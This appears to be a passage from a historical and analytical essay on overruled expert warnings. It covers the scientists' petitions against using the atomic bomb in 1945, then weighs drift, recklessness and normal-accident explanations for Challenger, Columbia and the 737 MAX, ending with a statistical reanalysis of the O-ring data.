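The panel replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It advised telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it, and asking how they might cooperate. It reported that some scientists wanted only a demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the bomb. Others wanted to use it to save American lives, and thought this would also improve the chances of preventing future wars. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

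This did not answer Franck's proposal. The panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but Franck, as von Hippel and Yoshida point out, wanted to show the bomb to the allies as a first step towards arms control. Supporters of a demonstration therefore had to show that it would end the war, which nobody could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that neither the panel nor the Interim Committee seriously considered the report's ideas on international control.

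The panel ended by saying it had no "special competence" in political, social or military problems. But the Interim Committee had the scientific support it wanted, and on 21 June it reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb without warning.

One member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, later changed his mind and wrote a memorandum opposing an attack without a warning or a diplomatic attempt to obtain Japan's surrender. After leaving his post on 1 July, he saw Truman at the White House and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the question of invasion carefully.

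### Szilard's petitions

When the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near. He had given up hope of dissuading the government, but he wanted scientists to go on record against bombing cities. In a letter to colleagues (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protesting could have cost those Germans their lives, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

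In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), the first version of his petition, Szilard asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called them a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but others objected to the wording, so he rewrote it to win more support.

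The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dropped the passages on ruthlessness and accepted that atomic attacks might be effective. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Szilard added a warning that cities everywhere would face sudden annihilation if rival powers acquired the bomb without controls.

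| Version | What it asked | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | No use in the present phase of the war | 59 |
| Alternative text, 13 July | No use until Japan had received acceptable terms and a convincing warning, and the allies shared responsibility | 18 |
| Chicago, 17 July | No use unless Japan had refused detailed public terms | 70 |
| Oak Ridge, July | Describe and demonstrate the weapon, then give Japan time to think before unrestricted use | At least 67 |

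Accounts differ slightly on how many people signed. The fullest reconstruction is by Howard Gest, a microbiologist who signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and later searched the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he estimates that about 150 people signed the three versions in the government's file. He never found evidence that Szilard knew how many had signed at Oak Ridge.

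Eugene Wigner, a physicist from Chicago, brought the petition to Oak Ridge. It spread quickly until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb was nearly ready. Many of the project's workers could not have signed anyway, because secrecy rules kept them from knowing what they were making.

Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Szilard had hoped that the physicist Edward Teller would collect signatures there, but Oppenheimer talked Teller out of it. Teller recalled Oppenheimer saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about it. Yet weeks earlier Oppenheimer had given political advice himself when he signed the panel's recommendations on how to use the bomb. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving way, but the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer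 all along. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and liked the idea, but assumed that the military had already decided.

### The poll at Chicago

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, who had become the Chicago laboratory's director, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed them five options in private, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the scientific staff the poll covered.

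| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Hold a public demonstration but do not use the bomb militarily | 16 | 11% |
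| Keep the work secret and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Ptak puts the poll before the first test of the bomb on 16 July. If so, it was probably held on Thursday 12 July, and the scientists voted without knowing whether the bomb would work.

The most popular option was the vaguest. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a remote naval base or something close to what happened at Hiroshima. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge at Oak Ridge, added its votes to those for the first option and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added them to the votes for the third option and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both sums are correct, but the poll did show that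 only 15% chose the option closest to the panel's advice, and that hardly anyone wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war.

### How the petition was too late

Szilard wanted to send the signed petition straight to the White House, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope, asking that it be opened only by the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and Gest gives conflicting accounts of whether Stimson had returned. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put the petition in a secret file.

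Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman with suitable comments, because he thought this would help keep the scientists' political activity in "proper channels". He also told Groves that Szilard had prompted other petitions, and that the papers as a whole supported the current plans. The three petitions that Gest counted all called for conditions or limits on the bomb's use. Nichols's account suggests that some scientists petitioned in favour of using it, but he was trying to play down Szilard's support.

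In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept records of the Interim Committee's meetings, explained why the petition had gone no further. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But the petitioners were appealing against the panel's advice, so they would have had to express their views through people who disagreed with them. Arneson also described the petition as opposing any use of the bomb in the war, but the final version did not.

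Groves wanted to contain Szilard as well as his petition. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser on 4 July, the date of Szilard's cover letter, to ask for help against Szilard and his colleagues. The FBI was already following Szilard. After the war, someone compiled lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The museum reports that few signers kept working on weapons, because some could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

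The appeals failed in all three ways that a builder's warning can fail. Byrnes rejected Szilard's memorandum, Groves and Harrison blocked the signed petition, and Teller chose not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos.

### The decision-makers' reasons

In a 1947 article in *Harper's Magazine*, Stimson wrote that only a "tremendous shock" would extract a genuine surrender from the emperor and his military advisers, and that it would save many more lives than it took. He did not mention the Szilard petition. The article appeared under Stimson's name, but James Conant, a member of the Interim Committee, and McGeorge Bundy, Stimson's assistant, wrote much of it to head off second-guessing. It is therefore better evidence of how the government wanted to explain the decision than of how officials made it.

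The military situation in June 1945 supports part of his argument. Allied policy required unconditional surrender, and military leaders thought only an invasion would achieve it. A single firebombing raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 90,000 people, but Japan had not surrendered, and American casualties at Iwo Jima and Okinawa had been heavy, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945). Officials who had already accepted the burning of Tokyo did not see destroying another city as a new kind of act. Truman later called the bomb "nothing else but an artillery weapon".

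Other historians stress explanations that Stimson left out. Gar Alperovitz argues that the government used the bomb to gain a postwar advantage over the Soviet Union, rather than to defeat Japan. Barton Bernstein thinks that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in the decision, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. If he is right, Szilard addressed his petition to a president who wasn't making the decision.

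It probably would not have mattered much if Truman had read the petition. Bard, who had far more standing, had already put part of the case to him in person. Clark Clifford, a later adviser, wrote that Truman told him he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Clifford was recalling this decades later, and his account is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's, but neither gives reason to think a petition would have changed the outcome.

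### Would the alternatives have worked?

Von Hippel and Yoshida examined two ways of demonstrating the bomb to Japan. The first was to explode it at night over the middle of Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 km (9 miles) across, so it need not have caused damage on land. But the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, some of those might have been blinded, and nothing would have remained to show what the bomb could do. The second was to bomb a forest in the mountains within 50 km (31 miles) of Tokyo. People in the city would have seen the flash, and flattened trees across an area 3 km wide would have remained as evidence.

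They think the forest might have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which are about 700 and 950 km from Tokyo. But Japan's military leaders played down even Hiroshima. They reportedly told the cabinet that it could have been a conventional bomb, and advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. They could have dismissed a destroyed forest in the same way, but their response to Hiroshima also weakens the panel's assumption that direct military use would end the war.

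Many historians now give more weight to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. Von Hippel and Yoshida cite Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) as perhaps the most authoritative account. The blockade had also cut Japan off from outside supplies. This evidence makes the bombings look less decisive, but it doesn't show that Japan would have surrendered by mid-August without them.

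The effect of changing the surrender terms is harder to judge. On 26 July the Allies published terms in the Potsdam Proclamation, which promised Japanese soldiers a return to peaceful lives and threatened destruction if Japan refused. Japan did not accept. Truman could therefore have claimed that he had largely met the condition in Szilard's final petition, although the proclamation mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future. Historians still disagree about whether promising to keep the emperor would have brought an earlier surrender.

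The effect on the arms race is just as uncertain. Burr, a historian of nuclear policy, writes that the bombings hastened the Soviet bomb project, as Franck's committee had feared. But he suggests that the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have helped create the taboo that has prevented any nuclear attack since. Compton made a similar argument in his covering note. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that restraint would have reassured Stalin or created as strong a taboo.

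### Builders on both sides

Boisjoly testified that no engineer at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching Challenger. But in 1945 four of the Manhattan Project's most eminent physicists supported using the atomic bomb, as did 23 of the scientists polled at Chicago. An official who wanted to use it could therefore consult scientists who agreed, rather than overrule them all. Stimson's committee had chosen its panel before the dissenters organised.

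Neither the panel nor the scientists who opposed using the bomb had the relevant expertise. The panel admitted this, but its advice carried no less weight. Oppenheimer, however, cited the same lack of expertise as a reason for Teller to keep quiet. In practice, only scientists who disagreed with the policy were expected to stay out of politics.

Szilard and his co-signers accepted that atomic attacks might work. They objected to killing civilians when Japan might surrender without it, and to the precedent this would set. Better data could not have settled this dispute, though it might have settled the ones at Thiokol and Boeing.

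### What the scientists did next

In August 1945 Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves's office had it stamped "Secret" again, and an officer explained that readers might think dissension had slowed the work. The petition stayed classified until 1958. Rabinowitch got permission to publish the Franck Report in May 1946, but only with eight changes, according to Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy. Army censors had already inked out one whole sentence of the original and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand".

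The scientists had more success in public than inside the project. Members of Franck's group were central to founding the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973. In October 1945, he and John Simpson, a physicist who had signed the petition, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public about nuclear weapons. Szilard helped lead the campaign that put American atomic energy under civilian control. The four members of the Scientific Panel were uneasy too, and wrote to Stimson on 17 August about the future of national security. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* describes Oppenheimer's growing concern about the bomb's military and political consequences.

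The scientists did not get the international control that Franck's committee had considered most important. Szilard went on campaigning for it, and he also wrote a story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which Russian occupiers charge him over Hiroshima and he offers his petition as a defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record, arguing that Szilard should have known better than to send it through General Groves.

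## Were the people who overruled the warnings reckless, or had their organisations drifted?

One common explanation for an overruled warning is bad communication. In Szilard's story, for example, the prosecutor blames him for sending his petition through the wrong man. Another explanation is that the managers knew the danger and gambled. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that organisations drift, accepting a little more risk each time. Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argued that some technologies are so complicated that accidents will happen whoever runs them. These explanations differ on whether better evidence, another channel or different people would have changed the outcome, so they can be tested on the four cases.

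Recklessness here means knowingly taking a serious risk for something worth less than what is put in danger. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes the danger is small may be careless or mistaken, but is not reckless in this sense.

### Did the managers gamble?

Researchers on corporate crime use the term "amoral calculator" for someone who breaks a rule whenever he expects to gain more than the likely penalty would cost him. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), gives the Ford Pinto as a famous example. An internal memo compared the cost of redesigning the car with the cost of the deaths a redesign would prevent, at $200,000 a life, and Ford kept building the car. But Frank Cullen, who wrote the leading study of the case, told her that Ford's managers may have thought they were just doing good business by the norms of their industry.

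A manager who knowingly gambles already understands the warning, so repeating it achieves nothing. New evidence would sway him only if it made the odds look much worse. Heavier penalties, a more scrupulous manager, or a way to take the warning to someone who would bear the consequences of an accident might work.

Early accounts of Challenger described NASA's managers as reckless. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, which needed frequent flights to earn fees from satellite companies. Vaughan chose the case because she wanted an organisation that had broken its rules under pressure. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

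The managers sounded more worried than that. The night before the launch, Hardy told his advisers not to let him "make a dumb mistake", according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center. Two years later, Mulloy said if the engineers had made one fatal error, it was accepting the damage to the nozzle joint in 1985. Both men had reason to sound careful after the accident, but documents from before it show the same mistaken confidence in the joint.

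The evidence that managers deliberately put business ahead of safety is stronger at Thiokol. The company's contract offered up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, and at most 1% for safety. On 26 December 1985 NASA announced rules for a competition to find a second supplier of booster motors. This threat to Thiokol's monopoly, which the Commission overlooked, gave its managers a reason to please Marshall a month later. But the contract also carried a large penalty for a major failure, so knowingly risking a shuttle would have made poor financial sense.

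Of the people at NASA in 2003, Ham is the hardest to clear. She had said the case for flying after the earlier foam loss was lousy, and Austin had told her in writing that foam could do fatal damage. She still did not seek pictures. But she believed that NASA could do nothing about serious damage, which would have made the pictures useless. Dittemore seems to have been sincere. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident he held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit the wing, discounted it as a probable cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

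Boeing comes closest to the amoral calculator. Its staff knew what simulator training would cost and deliberately described MCAS in a way that made a training requirement less likely. But nobody has found a memo in which Boeing weighed crashes against money. Boeing misjudged the danger that made the training necessary, and the test pilots who dismissed the engineers' questions apparently thought the software was safe.

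The model has also done poorly in wider research. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The sample is small, and people who make such calculations may avoid writing them down.

### How an organisation drifts

Vaughan expected to find rule-breaking. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, she picked the three most controversial apparent violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all three. Commissioners took the word "waiver" to mean that a manager had brushed a requirement aside, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure.

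Her explanation starts with what the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters expected to see. The shuttle was a new design that flew repeatedly, so everyone assumed it would come back with some damage. Most flights had no trouble with the seals. When a seal did come back burned, the group treated the burn as a sign of increased risk, investigated, and found a local cause such as a hole in the putty. They made a fix and calculated that the remaining damage was tolerable. The next flight often came back with no burned seals.

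That calculation then became the standard for judging the next burned ring. NASA had originally expected no erosion, then accepted erosion up to a calculated limit, and eventually stopped reporting erosion as an anomaly if it was within past experience. Each step was small and supported by an engineering argument. Vaughan thinks the group would have recognised the danger if all the damage had appeared at once, or on every flight.

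She gives two reasons why the belief lasted. The first is what she calls the culture of production. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative proof from the Apollo programme. It added pressure over cost and schedule in the 1970s, and many procedures for managing contractors in the 1980s. The booster group tried to satisfy all three. It had numbers to support each flight, stopping for long tests would have been expensive, and following every procedure reassured its members that they were right.

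The other reason is structural secrecy. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and the reviewers above the booster group could not study them all. They challenged the group's presentations, sometimes fiercely, but depended on the group for the data. They could catch a weak argument more easily than a wrong assumption that everyone below them shared.

On a call the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to argue against a position they had helped to build. They hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and did not check their charts together. NASA's managers found errors and criticised them as they would have criticised a weak case for flying. Vaughan argues that this was the wrong standard for a recommendation to wait, and that the judgement of the people closest to the hardware should have counted even without numbers. She also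 concludes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe, and that the remaining engineer had not spoken during it.

Her claim that nobody broke a rule goes too far. *The Challenger Accident* describes a 1983 change that supports her, since it relieved Marshall of reporting many booster problems to Houston. But Marshall still had to report problems with the most critical parts, including the joint. Managers also had to discuss problems with these parts at the final review in Washington, and the amount of detail varied. A safer conclusion is that the managers mostly followed their rules and sincerely believed they were doing so.

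A deeper problem with the drift explanation is that the drift did not affect everyone equally. Boisjoly and Thompson belonged to the same group as their managers and had heard the same reassurances, yet they argued for delay and their managers did not. This may be because the two engineers had studied the soot and the stiff rubber at first hand. Even so, anyone who blames a shared culture has to explain why the engineers broke from it first.

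### What would have stopped a drifting organisation?

If Vaughan is right, another memo like the earlier ones would have changed little, because the group would have fitted it into what it already believed. A clear pattern in the numbers might have persuaded the group, since numbers were what it trusted.

Field-joint problems had been more common on colder launches. They occurred on three of the 20 earlier flights launched at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four launched below 63°F (17°C). If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it relies on a dividing line chosen after seeing the results. But the forecast of 29°F (−2°C) was also 3.6 standard deviations below the average launch temperature.

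Two Commission investigators, neither of them an engineer, did this comparison after the accident. Vaughan and Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on presenting data, both think it would have stopped the launch. But Aerossurance points out that nobody may have had all the figures in one place that evening.

If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers should change little, because their successors would face the same deadlines and read the same summaries. Columbia is a rough test of this. In 1996 she noted that few of the senior officials who had lived through Challenger were still at NASA, and that budget pressure had returned. Seven years later, largely different managers accepted foam strikes as their predecessors had accepted burned seals. One repetition within one agency is weak evidence for a general rule, but it counts against the idea that NASA had simply employed the wrong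 people in 1986.

An outsider has a better chance than another insider of seeing what employees take for granted. Vaughan suggests that regulators should visit often enough to see it, without adopting the local culture. She thinks that people should answer for the harm they cause, but that punishment alone leaves the next person in the job exposed to the same pressures.

Her theory explains the MAX less well. The O-rings had survived 24 flights and foam had been falling off for 112, but MCAS had no comparable history when Boeing's engineers questioned it, because the aircraft had not entered service. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the MAX as an example, citing Boeing's stepwise expansion of the software's authority and the FAA's long trust in Boeing. That trust is a good candidate for drift. The paper's claim that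 Boeing's engineers knew the risks is too simple, because some of them had told colleagues there was no safety problem.

### The evidence beyond NASA

The widest survey, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that it found consistent signs of the normalization of deviance in every sector.

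This is good evidence that the pattern can occur outside NASA, but much weaker evidence of how often it causes accidents. Researchers usually look for normalised deviance after a disaster, and they have little reason to study an organisation that tolerated an anomaly for decades without harm. A proper test would need records from organisations that drifted without an accident, and from some that had accidents without drifting. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their cases, which they chose because the records were unusually full.

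Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and hope it will guide studies that use primary data. Researchers on a University of Aberdeen project, which produced its own review of the subject, still find too little work on how and why the process develops in the energy industry.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes two properties of a dangerous system. Interactive complexity means that small failures in seemingly unrelated parts can combine in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that events happen fast, nobody can pause the process or isolate the failed part, and there is no slack for improvising a recovery. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no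 one could have prevented by being more careful. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open beside the pump room. Heat in the room thinned the leaking oil, which ran past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody aboard could have known that a slight jolt would start a fire two compartments away.

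In such a system, builders can hardly give a useful warning, because they don't know which failures will combine. Different operators would be just as baffled, and a better reporting line wouldn't help without a specific warning to pass on. The remedy is to change the system. Perrow thinks air traffic control became safer partly because better organisation and technology made it less complex and less tightly coupled.

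The four cases are poor examples of this theory because the builders named the danger. Boisjoly identified the joint, the weather and the way the seal would fail. Rocha's colleagues suspected the wing and asked to see it, and a Boeing engineer asked about a single sensor three years before one failed. Columbia also had plenty of slack during its 16 days in orbit, until re-entry. The theory doesn't apply to the atomic bomb, which worked as its designers intended.

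Perrow does help to explain why the shuttle's joint was so difficult to understand. He cites an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* who argued that the backup parts engineers add for safety also add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Thiokol modelled the joint on the Titan rocket's and added a second O-ring. The joint had to be longer to hold the second ring, which made it more flexible, and the leak check on the two rings damaged the putty. Damage at a nozzle joint occurred on 12% of flights when technicians used the lowest air pressure for the check, and on 88% when they used the highest. The pilots of the MAX also faced something like the kind of accident Perrow describes, with several alarms and a system most of them had never heard of. But the complexity in the cockpit doesn't explain why Boeing left the question about the sensor unresolved.

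### Did the warnings get lost?

The Commission put much of the blame for Challenger on communication at Marshall, whose managers had not told their superiors how serious the joint problem was. If that was the main cause, another way for warnings to reach those superiors would have prevented the accident, even with the same data and the same managers.

*The Challenger Accident* argues that this reading oversimplifies. Marshall's managers had studied the joint, concluded that it was safe, and told their superiors so. The chapter attributes their silence about awkward details to confidence rather than a plan to hide anything. In August 1985 they told headquarters that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints had eroded, and headquarters let the flights continue. Michael Weeks, a senior official there, recalled that people had thought of the booster as one of the "least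 worrisome" parts of the programme. Clearer reporting would mostly have given headquarters the same false reassurance.

The chapter draws heavily on the recollections of people with reputations to defend, and NASA published it. But it also calls the engineering analysis behind their confidence weak, and some of its evidence supports the Commission's account. Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the August briefing about low temperatures making the sealing problem worse. The night before the launch, Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, told his boss that he supported Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not pass this on, and Powers did not raise it with anyone more senior.

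The historians are therefore more convincing about the years up to 1985, and the Commission is more convincing about the night before the launch. By then the warning had become specific, and the people who could have stopped the launch had not spent years persuading themselves to accept the joint.

Communication failed in a similar way over Columbia, when Ham did not learn who wanted the pictures. Another channel might have helped there, although the safety officials who heard of the request left the matter to the shuttle's managers. At Boeing, some of the gaps in communication were deliberate. The FAA would not have learned much from a new reporting line if the people using it had agreed on how to describe MCAS.

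### The cases side by side

| | Challenger | Columbia | 737 MAX | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Cold would keep the booster joints from sealing | Foam might have damaged the wing, and only pictures could show how badly | MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly | A surprise attack would kill civilians and start an arms race |
| **Who gave it** | Thiokol's seal engineers | NASA and contractor engineers | Individual Boeing engineers | Franck's committee, Szilard and the petitioners |
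| **How far it travelled** | To Marshall's managers, but not to the officials who approved the launch | To several managers, but Ham did not hear who wanted the pictures | Mostly to colleagues | To Byrnes and, in summary, the Interim Committee; the petition stopped at Stimson's office |
| **Who had to prove what** | The engineers, that launching was unsafe | The engineers, that the damage was dangerous | Boeing, that the aircraft was safe; after certification, anyone who wanted to ground it | Supporters of a demonstration, that it would end the war |
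| **Cost of delay** | About two days for warmer weather; 27 months for a planned redesign | Interrupted experiments, and possibly the Node 2 date | A redesign, and $200 million to nearly $400 million to Southwest if simulator training followed | In the officials' view, a longer war and more American deaths |
| **Best explanation** | Drift, then a blocked warning on the last night | Drift, made worse by poor communication | Commercial calculation combined with a sincere misjudgement of the danger | An open choice |

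The disruption a delay would have caused does little to show whether managers were reckless or their organisations had drifted. Waiting two days to launch Challenger in better weather would have caused little disruption, and so would taking pictures of Columbia. But both requests also put later flights in doubt, so managers who were sure of the hardware would have expected them to start a much more disruptive dispute.

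### Why the atomic bomb does not fit

The officials of 1945 chose in committee to use the bomb and confirmed the choice after hearing that some scientists wanted only a demonstration, so they did not drift into it. Stimson's later defence compared the lives lost with the lives he believed the bomb had saved, but that calculation does not make him an amoral calculator, someone who breaks a rule for his organisation's benefit and hopes to avoid the penalty. He broke no rule that anyone was enforcing, and he defended the decision in moral terms.

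Officials had already gone through something like normalisation when they accepted the burning of Tokyo, and Vaughan suggests that armies and states can come to treat terrible acts as ordinary. But this does not explain why the officials rejected the specific alternatives they were offered. Vaughan's theory is also about people who take the absence of harm as evidence of safety, whereas the harm at Tokyo was obvious and intended.

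Better communication would not have made the appeals succeed either, since Byrnes had heard Szilard in person and Truman had heard Bard. Evidence that Japan was about to surrender might have persuaded some officials, but the scientists had none.

Having different people on the committee might have mattered most. Bard sat on the same committee as Byrnes, knew the same secrets, and came to think that the United States should warn Japan before using the bomb. A committee with more members like him might have recommended a warning, even if every scientist at Chicago had kept quiet.

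## How strong must a warning be before a project should stop?

The accidents confirmed the engineers' fears about Challenger's seals, Columbia's wing and the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. But managers hear a warning before anyone knows the outcome, and some warnings are wrong, so hindsight from these cases is not enough to show that managers should do what their engineers advise. It is better to compare how likely disaster looked at the time with how likely it had to be for waiting to be the better choice. For Challenger, the surviving record is good enough to attempt that comparison in numbers.

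### What the O-ring record showed

The night before the Challenger launch, the managers looked for a link between cold and seal damage only among flights with damaged seals. They left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature.

The table in Simonoff (1999) covers all but one of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, leaving out the flight whose boosters sank. Each shuttle had six field joints, each with a primary O-ring of the kind that failed on Challenger. Seven flights came back with at least one of these rings damaged, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of the seven had two damaged rings each, and the others had one. On a graph, these seven points form a shallow U with no trend. A link with temperature appears when the 16 undamaged flights are added, because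 they all fall between 66°F and 81°F. The damaged flights averaged 64°F (18°C) and the undamaged ones 72°F (22°C).

Much of the weakness in the engineers' case came from the flight at 75°F. In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, Cherry asks whether people would have seen the trend even on the incomplete graph if that flight had returned with one damaged ring instead of two.

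The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known analysis of these data in 1989, and Cherry's handout reprints its opening. They asked what would have proved the launch unsafe. They answered that the proof could only be a probability, because seals fail partly by chance.

They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some measured quantity. Here the event is damage to a primary ring, with probability p, and the quantity is the joint temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit. For the 23 flights, the best-fitting equation is

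ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, so each degree of cooling raises the odds by about 12%. The equation gives a ring a 14% chance of damage at 60°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. At 31°F, the expected number of damaged primary rings is about five out of six.

A damaged primary ring does not destroy a shuttle if the secondary ring behind it holds, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated how often damage to the primary ring would lead to failure of the secondary. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to around 2%.

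These estimates are less certain than they look, because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F and the equation extrapolates 22 degrees beyond the data. In a student exercise based on the 1989 paper, Jackson calculated that at 36°F the chance of damage to a single ring could plausibly be between 13% and 97%. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression is unsuitable for extrapolating that far. They would have experts judge how strongly cold affects the rubber, calculate the risk under several such judgements, and then choose which to act on. Their criticism of the precise figure is fair, but the plate tests at Thiokol had already shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back, which gave a physical reason to expect the trend to continue below 53°F.

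### Tufte's criticism of the charts

Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for not presenting this evidence. In *Visual Explanations*, he found that none of the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the teleconference compared damage with temperature for every flight. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights. He called this a "scandalous discrepancy" between the task and the images, and wrote that with the right graph "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in such cold.

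Tufte also thought the engineers had focused on the wrong kind of damage. They emphasized blow-by, the leakage of hot gas past a ring, which had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so NASA's managers could cite the warm flight as a counterexample. They could not have done so if the engineers had focused on erosion, the burning away of the ring itself, because the 75°F flight had none. On Tufte's scale, which weighted each kind of damage by severity, the 53°F flight scored 11 and the 75°F flight scored 4.

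Roger Boisjoly answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), written with Robison, Hoeker and Young. They mainly argue that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph, because they knew the ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at every launch, among much other data, and received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because working out each ring's temperature required a history of the weather at the pad. On the January 1985 flight, for example, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at about 53°F after days of cold.

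They also defend the choice of blow-by. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and blow-by is the direct sign of that, whereas an eroded ring may still seal. Boisjoly had already told the teleconference that the cold flight's soot was darker and more extensive than the warm flight's. By this account, the warm flight fitted the engineers' theory, since the seals could leak on an ordinary day but leaked much more in the cold.

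Boisjoly was defending his conduct, but Tufte's own count of the temperatures in the charts supports him on the main point. It also casts doubt on the claim in the 1989 paper, repeated in the online course text *Case study*, that people at the teleconference studied a graph of the damaged flights. They had temperatures for only two of the seven flights, so they could not have plotted all seven. The graph in textbooks is more likely the Commission's later reconstruction of how the managers had reasoned.

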